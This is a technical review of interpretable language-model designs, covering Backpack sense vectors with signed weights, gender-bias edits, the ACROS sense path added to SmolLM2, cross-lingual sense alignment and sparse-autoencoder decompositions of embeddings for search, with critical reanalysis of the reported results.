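Signed weights raise the correlation by a third at the smallest size, bringing the Backpack level with the Transformer, but the Transformer is ahead again at the largest size. None of these are good sentence embeddings by current standards. BERT scores 0.593 on the same test, and SimCSE, a model trained for sentence similarity, scores 0.856.

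The improvement may come from removing a component that all the vectors share, rather than from senses that represent meaning better. Cosine similarity works badly when this common component is large, and subtracting one average of sense vectors from another tends to cancel it. A trained classifier can compensate for a common component, and with classifiers the advantage mostly disappears. Accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews was 73.1% for the differential Backpack and 71.8% for the softmax one, a difference within the margin of error. The differential Backpack was worse at identifying parts of speech, with 81.5% against 84.4%. An easy way to test this explanation would be to subtract the average embedding from the softmax Backpack's outputs before comparing them.

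Signed weights might also help an encoder such as iBERT, but these experiments covered only models that read from left to right.

### Reversing a gendered sense

Signed weights also allow a new kind of edit, which reverses a sense by making all its weights negative. For each of 20 profession nouns, Skianis and colleagues found the sense that most favours one of "he" and "she" over the other, which improves on Hewitt and colleagues' use of sense 10 for every noun. Skianis and colleagues then halved the weights of that sense, removed it, or reversed it.

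Their bias score is the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she". A score of 1.92 means that one pronoun is typically about seven times as likely as the other. To measure side effects, they calculated how far the probabilities of all the other words moved, as a KL divergence (in brackets):

| Model | Unedited | Sense removed | Sense reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 70M | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
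| Differential, 70M | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| Softmax, 170M | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| Differential, 170M | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| Softmax, 350M | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| Differential, 350M | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

At 170 million parameters, reversing the sense lowers bias by 39.7% in the differential Backpack and 31.4% in the softmax Backpack, and does a third as much harm in the differential one. At 350 million the reductions are 32.5% and 27.7%. At 70 million the softmax Backpack does better, and Skianis and colleagues can't explain why. General perplexity changed by less than 0.004 in every case, but 20 nouns are too rare to affect it much, so the KL divergence is the better measure of harm.

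The percentages overstate the differential Backpack's advantage because it starts out more biased. Someone choosing a model would care about the bias that remains. At 170 million parameters, reversing the sense in the differential model leaves a bias of 1.16 with side effects of 0.056, while removing it from the softmax model leaves 1.20 with side effects of 0.052. At 350 million, the softmax model is slightly lower on both, with 0.96 and 0.037 against 1.01 and 0.042. Signed weights therefore make a larger correction possible, but the corrected model ends up about as biased as a softmax Backpack after a simpler edit.

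### What the negative weights do

Skianis and colleagues illustrate the purpose of negative weights with "bank". They picked a finance sense and a river sense by their sense lenses and recorded the weight of each at the word itself, in two sentences:

| Model and sense | River sentence | Financial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, finance sense | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Differential, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
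| Softmax, finance sense | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Softmax, river sense | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The differential Backpack does give the river sense a negative weight in the financial sentence. But it also gives that sense a negative weight in the river sentence, where it is the right one, and gives the finance sense a positive weight there. Perhaps other words in the river sentence supply the river vocabulary. The softmax model gives the river sense a weight of only 0.06 in the financial sentence, so there was little of the wrong meaning to cancel.

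The sense lenses look cleaner in the differential Backpack than in the softmax model. For "rock", one sense of the differential Backpack lists "canyon" and another lists "punk" and "gig", while the two most relevant senses of the softmax model mix stones with music. In models with 64 senses, the differential Backpack has 37 senses whose similarities match human ratings well (a correlation above 0.6 on the WordSim-353 word pairs), compared with 8 in the softmax model.

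Subtraction is evidently a general part of how the model makes predictions, and ruling out wrong meanings of words like "bank" is a small part of it. Skianis and colleagues tested this on the trained model by setting all negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest to keep their total. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. If negative weights mainly ruled out wrong meanings, the loss should have risen most after ambiguous words, but it rose by 2.45 nats after words with a single meaning in the dictionary WordNet and by 2.24 nats after words with eight or more. It rose most, by 3.0 to 3.3 nats, after word fragments, punctuation and other tokens that WordNet doesn't list.

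The jump to 350 shows that the sense vectors and both softmaxes adapted to one another during training, so none of them works alone. It doesn't show that language modelling needs negative weights, since a model trained without them reaches 24.60.

A more direct test of ambiguity showed no consistent advantage for the differential model. The test used *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, where the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Skianis and colleagues tried several measures based on the mixing weights and outputs, and all of them got between 53% and 58% right, where guessing gets 50%. The negative part of the weights alone scored 55.3% in the 170-million-parameter model, so it carries a little information about meaning.

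This is weak evidence in either direction, because the models' ordinary hidden states did no better than 58%. The task is hard even for people, who score about 80% according to *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019). For example, the dataset labels "stream" as having different meanings in "stream of consciousness" and "two streams of development". In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found that many apparent errors by larger models are disagreements about how finely to divide meanings. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 75% on a new test of the same type, and 80% when also given a list of possible senses.

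One drawback of negative weights is that anyone who wants to read or edit the model has more weights to inspect. The share of weights smaller than 0.001 falls from 66% to 49%, although *Differential Transformer* predicted that subtraction would make attention sparser. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, also found less sparse attention in most layers of an ordinary Transformer with differential attention, and concluded that the benefits of differential attention come partly from the negative weights.

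The other drawback is that a sense vector's effect can reverse from one context to another. In the differential Backpack, every sense index gets both positive and negative weights, and 26 to 61% of the total is negative. If the sense lens lists "river" for a sense, that sense may therefore be making "river" less likely. If someone edited a sense of "Nauru" to predict "Yaren", the edit would make "Yaren" less likely wherever that sense had a negative weight. Skianis and colleagues didn't test edits to the sense vectors.

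### Senses read from a Transformer's attention heads

A Backpack has to learn its senses from scratch. It would be much cheaper to find them in a Transformer that already exists, and there is a natural place to look. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention head does two separable things. Its queries and keys decide which tokens to read from, and a pair of matrices, *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ, decides what to copy from them. Skianis and colleagues apply the second part of head ℓ to the ordinary embedding *E*(*x*) of each word *x*:

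$$C(x)_\ell = W_O^{\ell}\, W_V^{\ell}\, E(x)$$

The result depends only on the word, so it can serve as a sense vector, and it takes no further training. The 14-layer Transformer yields 112 senses per word this way (8 heads in each layer), and the 8-layer Transformer inside a Backpack yields 64. The table gives the best sense's correlation with human similarity ratings on the four sets of word pairs that Hewitt and colleagues used:

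| Senses | Number | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 14-layer Transformer | 112 | 0.322 | 0.179 | 0.493 | 0.475 |
| From the 8-layer Transformer | 64 | 0.365 | 0.249 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| Learned by the differential Backpack | 16 | 0.441 | 0.337 | 0.726 | 0.731 |

The learned senses score higher than the senses from attention heads in every comparison, even though picking the best of 112 gives the attention-head senses more chances to score well. On SimLex-999, the attention-head senses score no higher than the 0.37 of the Backpacks' plain word embeddings.

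This method is easy to beat, though. Only the heads in the first layer read word embeddings, so applying a later head's matrices to a raw embedding shows how the head would treat an input it never receives. When Skianis and colleagues tried to rebuild the Transformer's output from these pieces alone, the relative error was 85%. Most of what a Transformer computes therefore doesn't fit the form of a Backpack, at least when the senses are taken from its existing weights without training. Cruz and Aji instead train new senses for a frozen model, so these results are weak evidence about how well their method works.

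## Adding sense vectors to a model that is already trained

Cruz and Aji's method, ACROS, leaves a trained Transformer unchanged and trains a sense path beside it. They first tried to convert a Transformer into a Backpack, but this ruined its predictions.

### Why conversion failed

The model was SmolLM2-360M, an English-only text generator with 362 million parameters. A Transformer normally compares its last hidden state, the vector its final layer produces at each position, with the vocabulary. The converted versions replaced that hidden state with a weighted sum of sense vectors.

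Cruz and Aji trained these versions in several ways. One simply continued training on text. Others used distillation, which trains a model to imitate the predictions of another, in this case the original SmolLM2. In some of the distilled versions they also froze the original Transformer and output embeddings, so that only the new sense parts could learn. The last column gives the share of fill-in-the-blank facts for which the model's top answer was right:

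| Version | Perplexity | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2 | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, continued training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, distillation | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| Converted, distillation, original parts frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |
| The same with 8 senses per token | 826.0 | 5.2% |
| ACROS | 25.09 | 31.8% |

Cruz and Aji explain the failure geometrically. They collected 10,000 of SmolLM2's hidden states, each 960 numbers long, and measured how much of the variance a given number of directions could capture. The best 32 directions, matching the number of senses per token in their main models, captured 84.9%. Capturing 95% took 287 directions, and 99% took 697. They argue that a converted Backpack forces all of the model's information about the next word through too few vectors.

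This comparison underestimates what a Backpack can do. The measurement uses the same 32 directions for all 10,000 hidden states, whereas a Backpack mixes 32 vectors for every token in view, and these vectors differ between tokens. Because the weights for each sense index add up to one, a text of *n* tokens leaves 32 × (*n* − 1) weights free to vary. From the 31st token on, that is at least 960, so the number of directions no longer shows that any hidden state is out of reach. Cruz and Aji concede that the sense vectors depend on the input and could span a larger space, so the measurement isn't a proof of impossibility. The positive weights still confine the output to a limited region, but that is a different restriction from having only 32 directions.

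Backpacks trained from scratch give better evidence about the effect of having few senses. The one that Skianis and colleagues trained had 16 senses per word and came within a few points of a Transformer's perplexity, so a small number of senses does not by itself make a model fail. The converted model that simply continued training could in principle have learned whatever a Backpack learns from scratch, so its perplexity of 357 is probably due more to its starting point and the length of its training than to its architecture.

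Cruz and Aji conclude that the output architecture is at fault, citing especially the frozen version, whose predictions collapsed even though the original weights could not change. A mismatch between the old Transformer and the new output seems a likelier explanation, since the same kind of output works when both parts are trained together. SmolLM2's Transformer was trained to produce hidden states that predict the next word directly. In the frozen Backpack, those hidden states must instead determine the mixing weights, and only a small new layer of queries and keys can adapt them to this use.

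### A sense path beside the original one

ACROS avoids the problem by adding the senses to the hidden state instead of replacing it. A new network turns each token's embedding into 32 sense vectors. A new layer computes the mixing weights from SmolLM2's hidden states, as in a Backpack. If *B*ᵢ is the original hidden state at position *i*, the new one is

$$H_i = B_i + g \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

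and SmolLM2's own output embeddings turn *H*ᵢ into logits. The gate *g* is a single number for the whole model. It starts at zero, so at first the predictions are exactly SmolLM2's. While it is zero, changing a sense vector can't change a prediction, so the first training step can improve predictions only by moving the gate. After that, the sense vectors begin to learn from the text as well.

All the original parameters stay frozen. The loss for the new parts is

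$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{text}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 L_{\text{copy}} + 0.005\, L_{\text{diversity}}$$

- *L*(text) is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
- *L*(copy) is the KL divergence between SmolLM2's predictions and the new model's. Both sets of logits are first divided by τ = 2, which gives unlikely words more influence.
- *L*(diversity) is the average squared cosine similarity between different sense vectors of the same token, which discourages them from becoming copies of one another.

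Training on 10.5 billion tokens took about 33 hours on four A100 GPUs. The new parts have 131 million parameters, over a third as many as SmolLM2, but slow it down by only 3 to 6% on a GPU.

The sense vectors seem to capture different aspects of a word. For "article", sense 14 is closest to "articles" and "published", sense 6 to "newspaper" and "press", and sense 21 to "ruling" and "judiciary". For the best sense, their similarities correlate with human ratings on the WordSim-353 word pairs at 0.487, compared with 0.139 in the frozen Backpack.

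The gate was −0.051 at the end of training. The minus sign is harmless, because flipping the signs of the gate and every sense vector would give the same model. But a sense lens for ACROS has to include the sign, or it will list the words that the sense makes less likely.

### Telling meanings apart

Cruz and Aji tested whether the senses can identify which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. For each of 7,253 occurrences, they ran the sentence and every candidate WordNet definition through the model. They described the word in context and each definition by 32 numbers, one for how active each sense index was, and chose the definition with the highest cosine similarity. Since the method answers every question, its F1 score is simply the percentage it gets right:

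| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BEM, trained on labelled examples | 79.0 |
| Always the first sense in WordNet | 65.2 |
| ACROS | 64.95 |
| SmolLM2's hidden states, same matching | 63.75 |
| SmolLM2, most probable definition | 56.24 |

ACROS had no labelled examples, so it unsurprisingly does worse than BEM. But it also does slightly worse than always picking the first meaning listed in WordNet, whatever the sentence. That rule is hard to beat because WordNet generally lists common meanings first, though a method that uses the context should have an advantage.

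The scores are also oddly similar. ACROS scored 64.91 with 8 senses. On other models, it scored 64.99 (Pythia-410M), 64.46 (OPT-350M) and 64.18 (a version of SmolLM2 almost five times as large). This may be because the method mostly chooses the first listed sense. Its accuracy on words for which the first sense is wrong would show whether this is true, but Cruz and Aji don't report it.

The hidden states that ACROS builds on score only 1.2 points lower. The difference is statistically reliable, but its small size suggests that the senses added little information about meaning. Cruz and Aji agree, and argue that ACROS makes information the model already had easier to reach cleanly.

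### Steering in the right direction, by very little

The steering test uses 5,161 cases in which people suggested substitutes for a word in context. For "article" in "The reporter filed the article before noon", someone might suggest "story" or "piece". Cruz and Aji give the model the sentence, followed by "A context-appropriate substitute for article is", and multiply the contribution of one sense of "article" by 1.2. An edit succeeds if it raises the total probability of the suggested substitutes by any amount. They measure the effect as the average change in the logarithm of that probability.

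| How the sense is chosen | Success | Effect | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the human substitutes | 100% | +0.00164 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best for the model's own top predictions | 89.8% | +0.00111 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Largest contribution | 49.6% | +0.00001 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| At random | 50.6% | −0.00001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The 100% result is almost guaranteed. A random sense succeeds about half the time, so someone who knows the answers and can choose among 32 senses will nearly always find one that works, even if the senses mean nothing. The 89.8% result is more useful, because a user could choose a sense this way without knowing the answers. But the model's top predictions probably include many of the human substitutes, and the same rule might also do well with 32 random vectors, a control that Cruz and Aji didn't run.

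The effects are tiny. An increase of 0.00111 in the log probability would raise a probability of 5% to about 5.006%. Cruz and Aji chose a small edit to limit side effects, but a larger one wouldn't help much. Multiplying by 1.2 adds a fifth of the sense's contribution, so deleting the best sense would lower the substitutes' probability by only about 0.8%. To double that probability, a user would have to multiply the sense by about 85, and nobody has measured what else this would change.

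Cruz and Aji also compared the senses with ordinary hidden states. For each case, they searched for the hidden-state coordinate that raised the human substitutes most when changed by a matched amount. This edit was 6.2 times as strong as the best sense edit, but its KL divergence was 31 times as large. They take this as evidence that senses steer "more surgically".

Their numbers don't support this. For very small edits, the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, but the KL divergence grows with its square. Shrinking the coordinate edit until its effect matched that of the sense edit would therefore divide its KL divergence by about 39, from 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than the sense edit's 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The same calculation favours the coordinate edit for the word "charge", the example they present in detail. The coordinate search did have more options, since it could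 move each of 960 coordinates in either direction. But at equal strength, these results show no sign that sense edits are more precise. Senses are still more convenient, because there are fewer of them to search and each belongs to a particular word.

### Aligning senses across languages

The last use of ACROS relies on SENSIA, a method Cruz and Aji had developed with David Adelani in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*. SENSIA teaches an English Backpack Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili or Turkish, using up to two million sentences paired with their translations. One loss makes the average sense mixtures of a sentence and its translation more similar, and those of unrelated sentences less similar. Another does the same for the Transformer's hidden state at the last token. An ordinary language-modelling loss keeps the model's text fluent, and its weight rises from 0.02 early in training to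 0.70 at the end.

To check whether the new language kept the structure of the English senses, the three researchers compared pairs of translated words. A word with 16 senses has 120 similarities between its own sense vectors, and they correlated the 120 values for the English word with those for its translation. They also looked for the rotation that best fits the target language's word mixtures onto the English ones, and measured the cosine similarity afterwards. Their control was the same English Backpack trained on the target language without either alignment loss:

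| Language | Correlation, SENSIA | Correlation, control | Cosine after rotation, SENSIA | Cosine after rotation, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Swahili | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Alignment has a real but modest effect, raising the correlation by about 0.1 in every language. Nearly two thirds or more of the correlation is present without alignment. Some of this may be unrelated to translation, because each sense index tends to play a similar role for all words. Pairing English words with random foreign words would show how much correlation to expect by default.

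SENSIA scored an average of 2.3 points higher on reasoning and reading tests than a method that aligns ordinary hidden states, but most of these scores are close to chance. On a two-choice test in Indonesian, where guessing would average 50%, SENSIA got 51.6% and the other method got 51.2%. The researchers also tuned the scoring formula for SENSIA and reused those settings for the other method, which gives SENSIA an advantage.

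When Cruz and Aji applied SENSIA to ACROS, the model found a sentence's translation among about a thousand candidates 98.8% of the time, up from 0.9%. Its average perplexity in the new languages was 7.94, compared with 79.3 for the frozen Backpack after similar training. This shows that ACROS keeps the original model's quality, but not that the senses contributed. The second half of SENSIA's training freezes the sense path, so the fluency gained during that half must come from the rest of the model. The natural comparison would be an ordinary SmolLM2 trained on the same sentence pairs, but the published results include only one without that training.

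### A handle on the model, but not a full account of it

In a Backpack, the sense contributions add up to the whole logit. In ACROS, they add up to only the part that the gate lets in:

$$\text{logit}(w) = e_w\cdot B_i + g\sum_{j,\ell}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(e_w\cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The term with *B*ᵢ is the original model's prediction, which is as opaque as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "piece" is 5.00 higher than that of "city". The original hidden state supplies 4.95 of this lead and the senses supply 0.05, including 0.03 from sense 14 of "article". A list of sense contributions would correctly rank sense 14 first and predict that removing it cuts the lead to 4.97, but it would leave almost all of the lead unexplained.

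A user can therefore adjust the senses in ACROS with a predictable effect on the model, while a Backpack's senses fully explain the output once the mixing weights are known. The difference shows when the senses are disturbed. In the Backpacks adapted with SENSIA, using only the strongest sense of each token raised the loss from about 3 to almost 9, and weighting all senses equally raised it to 10.1, close to the 10.8 of guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. In ACROS, setting the gate to zero would remove every sense and restore the original SmolLM2, and the perplexity would only change from 25.09 to 25.1.

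The senses are likely to play a small role because of how the model is trained. With the gate closed, the model copies SmolLM2 perfectly, so training favors using the senses only where they improve on it. Cruz and Aji give the sense path's "contribution ratio" as 1.7%, presumably its size relative to the original hidden state. With the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the ratio fell to 1.5% and the best steering effect fell by almost half. Making the diversity loss ten times as strong did not restore the quality of the senses. Cruz and Aji suspect that a better model leaves less for the senses to add, and suggest rewarding a more open gate.

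The same problem is well known in classifiers built from readable concepts, which might recognise a cat from "whiskers" and "tail". These models often have an extra channel for information that the concepts miss. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that such a model could predict entirely from the extra channel, without using the concepts, even if its last step is a simple weighted sum. To test for this, they replace the channel's content with something independent of the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Existing models trained only for accuracy did poorly, and adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the channel's original content improved them. Nobody has run the test on ACROS, but the frozen Backpack result strongly suggests that it would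 do poorly, because the Backpack's senses were trained to carry the prediction alone and still only reached a perplexity of 237.

The Steerling model of Madsen and colleagues also has a leftover term, but its training pushes that term towards zero. They report that the share of the logits that comes from the concept layer grows with training compute, the opposite of the trend in ACROS. This share includes concepts without labels, so a high share doesn't mean that people can interpret the whole prediction.

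The leftover path also limits what an edit can remove. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how an extra channel can weaken corrections to the concepts, because the predictor can get the same information from that channel. It proposes updating the channel whenever someone corrects a concept. ACROS has no such step. If a user deleted a gendered sense of "nurse", SmolLM2's hidden state would keep any stereotype it already contained. The user could compensate by pushing the sense in the opposite direction, but they would have to edit SmolLM2 itself to remove the stereotype.

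## The alternative: decomposing ordinary embeddings after training

ACROS adds sense vectors to a finished model. A more common method is to leave an ordinary encoder unchanged and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each of the encoder's embeddings as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. This works even for encoders available only through a company's servers, because the autoencoder needs only the embeddings.

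### How a sparse autoencoder works

The dictionary consists of directions in the embedding space, usually many more than the embedding has coordinates. Researchers call them features. The network rewrites an embedding *x* in three steps:

$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{TopK}(u), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The network first gives every feature a score, then keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The network also subtracts a vector *b*, roughly an average embedding, at the start and adds it back at the end. Training reduces the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² over many texts, without specifying what any feature should mean. The hope is that having one direction per topic is the best way to rebuild embeddings from few directions, since any text covers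 only a few of the many possible topics.

For example, a dictionary for two-coordinate embeddings might have four features: food (1, 0), law (0, 1), sport (−1, 0) and music (0, −1). Suppose a text about food regulation has the embedding (0.9, 0.3). If *b* is zero and each score is the dot product of the embedding with a feature's direction, the scores are 0.9, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.3. Keeping the two highest-scoring features, food and law, reconstructs the embedding exactly. Keeping only food gives (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.09, which is a tenth of the embedding's squared length.

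Losing that tenth matters when this text is compared with another, such as one about court procedure at (0.1, 0.9). Keeping one feature turns the second embedding into (0, 0.9) and loses only 1%. The dot product of the two original embeddings is 0.36, but that of their reconstructions is zero. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct each embedding quite well and still lose all the similarity between two texts.

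### Taking a search model's embeddings apart

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tried the method on SimLM, a model that embeds queries and passages for search. They trained autoencoders on its embeddings of the MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many features as an embedding has coordinates. Their version lets *k* vary from text to text around a chosen average.

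They measured the reconstruction error and how well search works when the rebuilt embeddings replace the originals. To test readability, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activate a feature most strongly, plus a random one that doesn't activate it, and asked it to identify the random one. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Average features kept | Variance lost | MRR@10 | Intruder found |
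|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0% | 0.411 | not applicable |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Keeping more features makes the rebuilt embeddings more accurate but the features harder to recognise. Even with 128 features, search quality is a tenth below that of SimLM's original embeddings. The intruder test is also rather generous because it uses only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Those passages can share a clear theme even when the ones that activate the feature more weakly do not.

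Park and colleagues named each feature by asking a language model to summarise what its top passages share. A passage about wages and house prices in the 1960s activates features for financial benchmarks of that period (strength 5.80), income (1.62), and the fashion and culture of the 1960s and 70s (1.58). These strengths give extra weight to rare features, because the most frequent ones tend to be abstract and hard to name.

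Given only the names and strengths of a passage's features, annotators picked it out of ten passages 94.3% of the time, though the other nine were random, so a rough idea of the topic was enough. In a harder task, they saw a query and two passages, with the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher with 90% to 94% accuracy. No comparison group did this task without the features, so most of the accuracy could come from ordinary judgement about which passage answers the query.

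In one set of pairs, SimLM had ranked a passage not marked as relevant above the marked one. Anyone who simply chose the better answer would usually have been wrong on these pairs, but the annotators were right 92.1% of the time, which suggests they were not doing that. However, they could see which features each passage shared with the query, so they might have counted the overlaps without reading the feature names.

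### From tokens to sentences

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, start one step earlier, with the token embeddings that an encoder averages into a sentence embedding. If each token embedding is roughly a sum of dictionary entries *d*, so is their average:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \;\approx\; \sum_k \bar z_k\, d_k, \qquad a_k = \bar z_k\,(d_k\cdot s)$$

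Here z̄ₖ is the average score of entry *k* over the *T* tokens, and *a*ₖ is the entry's contribution to the sentence embedding. Mean pooling makes iBERT's embeddings divisible in the same way, but iBERT's contributions sum exactly to the embedding, while this method's only approximate it.

Tehenan and colleagues use a small, supervised dictionary. Their main version has 64 entries for MiniLM's 384-dimensional embeddings, and the training objective also rewards predicting each word's part of speech and grammatical role. After training on 20,000 English sentences, one entry responded to adjectives such as "technical" and "major", another to parts of names such as "Wheeler" and "Fuller", and another to numbers. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence embeddings, and punctuation contributed little.

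The training objective included grammar, so grammatical entries mainly show that the training worked. Even with that training, 64-entry versions typically predicted parts of speech with an F1 score of about 0.8 but grammatical roles with only about 0.4. The lowest reconstruction error fell from 0.063 with 64 entries to 0.034 with 128. These are raw squared errors, so they can't be compared with Park and colleagues' percentages. Tehenan and colleagues didn't test any edits.

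### Removing a feature

Shin and Kim (2026) edited sentence embeddings in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoder for E5-large has 12,288 features, uses 32 of them for each sentence and reproduces 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. To edit a query, they set one feature to zero, rebuilt the embedding and searched with the result.

The main example is a sentence about updated safety guidelines that applied only to operators of heavy machinery. Setting the feature "Industrial Safety" to zero dropped the former top result to ninth place and moved up sentences about changed rules and permits. This is what a user would want, but the paper gives only a few examples and no success rate. Some features also combine unrelated meanings. One responds to "Ajax" as a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, so a user who wanted to remove football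 would also lose the ship.

The edited query also lacks the 7.4% of the variance that the autoencoder can't reproduce. Some of the reshuffling may come from this loss, and Shin and Kim could have checked by searching with the rebuilt but unedited query. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid the problem when they edit the internal vectors of a language model, by adding the reconstruction error back. If they change the score of feature *f* from *z*_f to α, the edited vector is

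$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f + (x-\hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original vector moved along one direction. LEACE and simpler methods make the same kind of edit, so an autoencoder is worth using only if it finds better directions or finds them without labelled examples.

### Searching with the features themselves

Instead of rebuilding embeddings, a search engine can index the features as if they were words. Park and colleagues did this with a variant of the BM25 formula. The table compares it with SPLADE, which describes a text by weighted vocabulary words, including related words that the text doesn't contain:

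| Index | Average entries per passage | Size | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39 | 0.67 GB | 0.183 |
| SPLADE | 92 | 2.60 GB | 0.340 |
| Features, small index | 23 | 0.57 GB | 0.343 |
| Features, large index | 65 | 1.27 GB | 0.368 |

The small index matches SPLADE with less than a quarter of the storage. It also does better than the embeddings rebuilt by the same autoencoder, which scored 0.328, so search works better without the reconstruction. The gain over plain word matching is clearest on 988 queries for which BM25 missed the right passage entirely, for instance because the query used "womb" and the passage had "uterus". On these, the large index scored 0.143, SPLADE 0.106 and SimLM itself 0.185.

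The strongest results come from SPLARE, which Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took an existing autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, froze it, and fine-tuned Llama for search. SPLARE keeps at most 40 features for each query and 400 for each document.

On the retrieval tasks of MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark, SPLARE scored 62.3, compared with 61.7 for a matching model that uses vocabulary words. Its advantage was larger for queries in low-resource languages (58.6 against 56.2), but it scored lower than the vocabulary model on computer code. In February 2026, SPLARE was among the ten best models on these retrieval tasks, though well behind the dense Qwen3 Embedding 8B, which scored 70.9.

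SPLARE is a hybrid, since the model learns to search through features that already exist. The features were named before the fine-tuning, and the names don't always fit. For a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule, the third-largest contribution came from a feature named "descriptions that contrast traditional experiences with unique local accommodation". The vocabulary model's top words included "Indian", "casualties" and "British", which are far easier to read, but that model ranked the right passage 23rd, while SPLARE ranked it fourth.

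In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) show how readable such a code can be when it works. They trained autoencoders on medical embeddings with an extra loss that brings queries closer to their relevant passages, then ranked passages by the cosine similarity of the codes. That similarity is an exact sum of the features' contributions, so those contributions fully explain a ranking.

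One query was about the laboratory monitoring that newborns on oral retinoids need. A passage about acne patients ranked 4th, while the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance all favoured the acne passage, which repeated those words. A feature for infant health favoured the correct passage and was zero for the acne passage. A developer can see what went wrong from these features, but not from a similarity score alone.

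The codes generalized poorly to other collections, though. For BGE, a general-purpose encoder, keeping 64 features raised ranking quality on the training collection from 53.1 to 57.1 but lowered it on all five other medical collections, in one case from 77.2 to 68.8. A version without sparsity also showed the gain, so it came mostly from the relevance labels.

The feature descriptions were also less accurate on other collections. When a language model used them to predict which features would be active in a text, its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. Bouchacourt and Brison found that the original embeddings' coordinates did worse on the same test in every collection. Five medical experts, pooling their answers, got 27 of 30 cases right, but those cases used only features drawn from the 60 with the best scores.

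### Do the features belong to the encoder?

A dictionary can rebuild embeddings accurately and still consist of the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per vector, recovered 43%. Shin and Kim use the fourth type, as do Bouchacourt and Brison, while Park and colleagues use one of the other three.

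Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of real language models, and handicapped some of them by fixing parts at random values. In one version the feature directions could move only a little from a random start. The handicapped autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
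| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on most of the evidence above, because the text-embedding studies rely on similar tests without this control. But they don't show that the learned features are meaningless. "A little" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so training can still determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. That is enough to learn something in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

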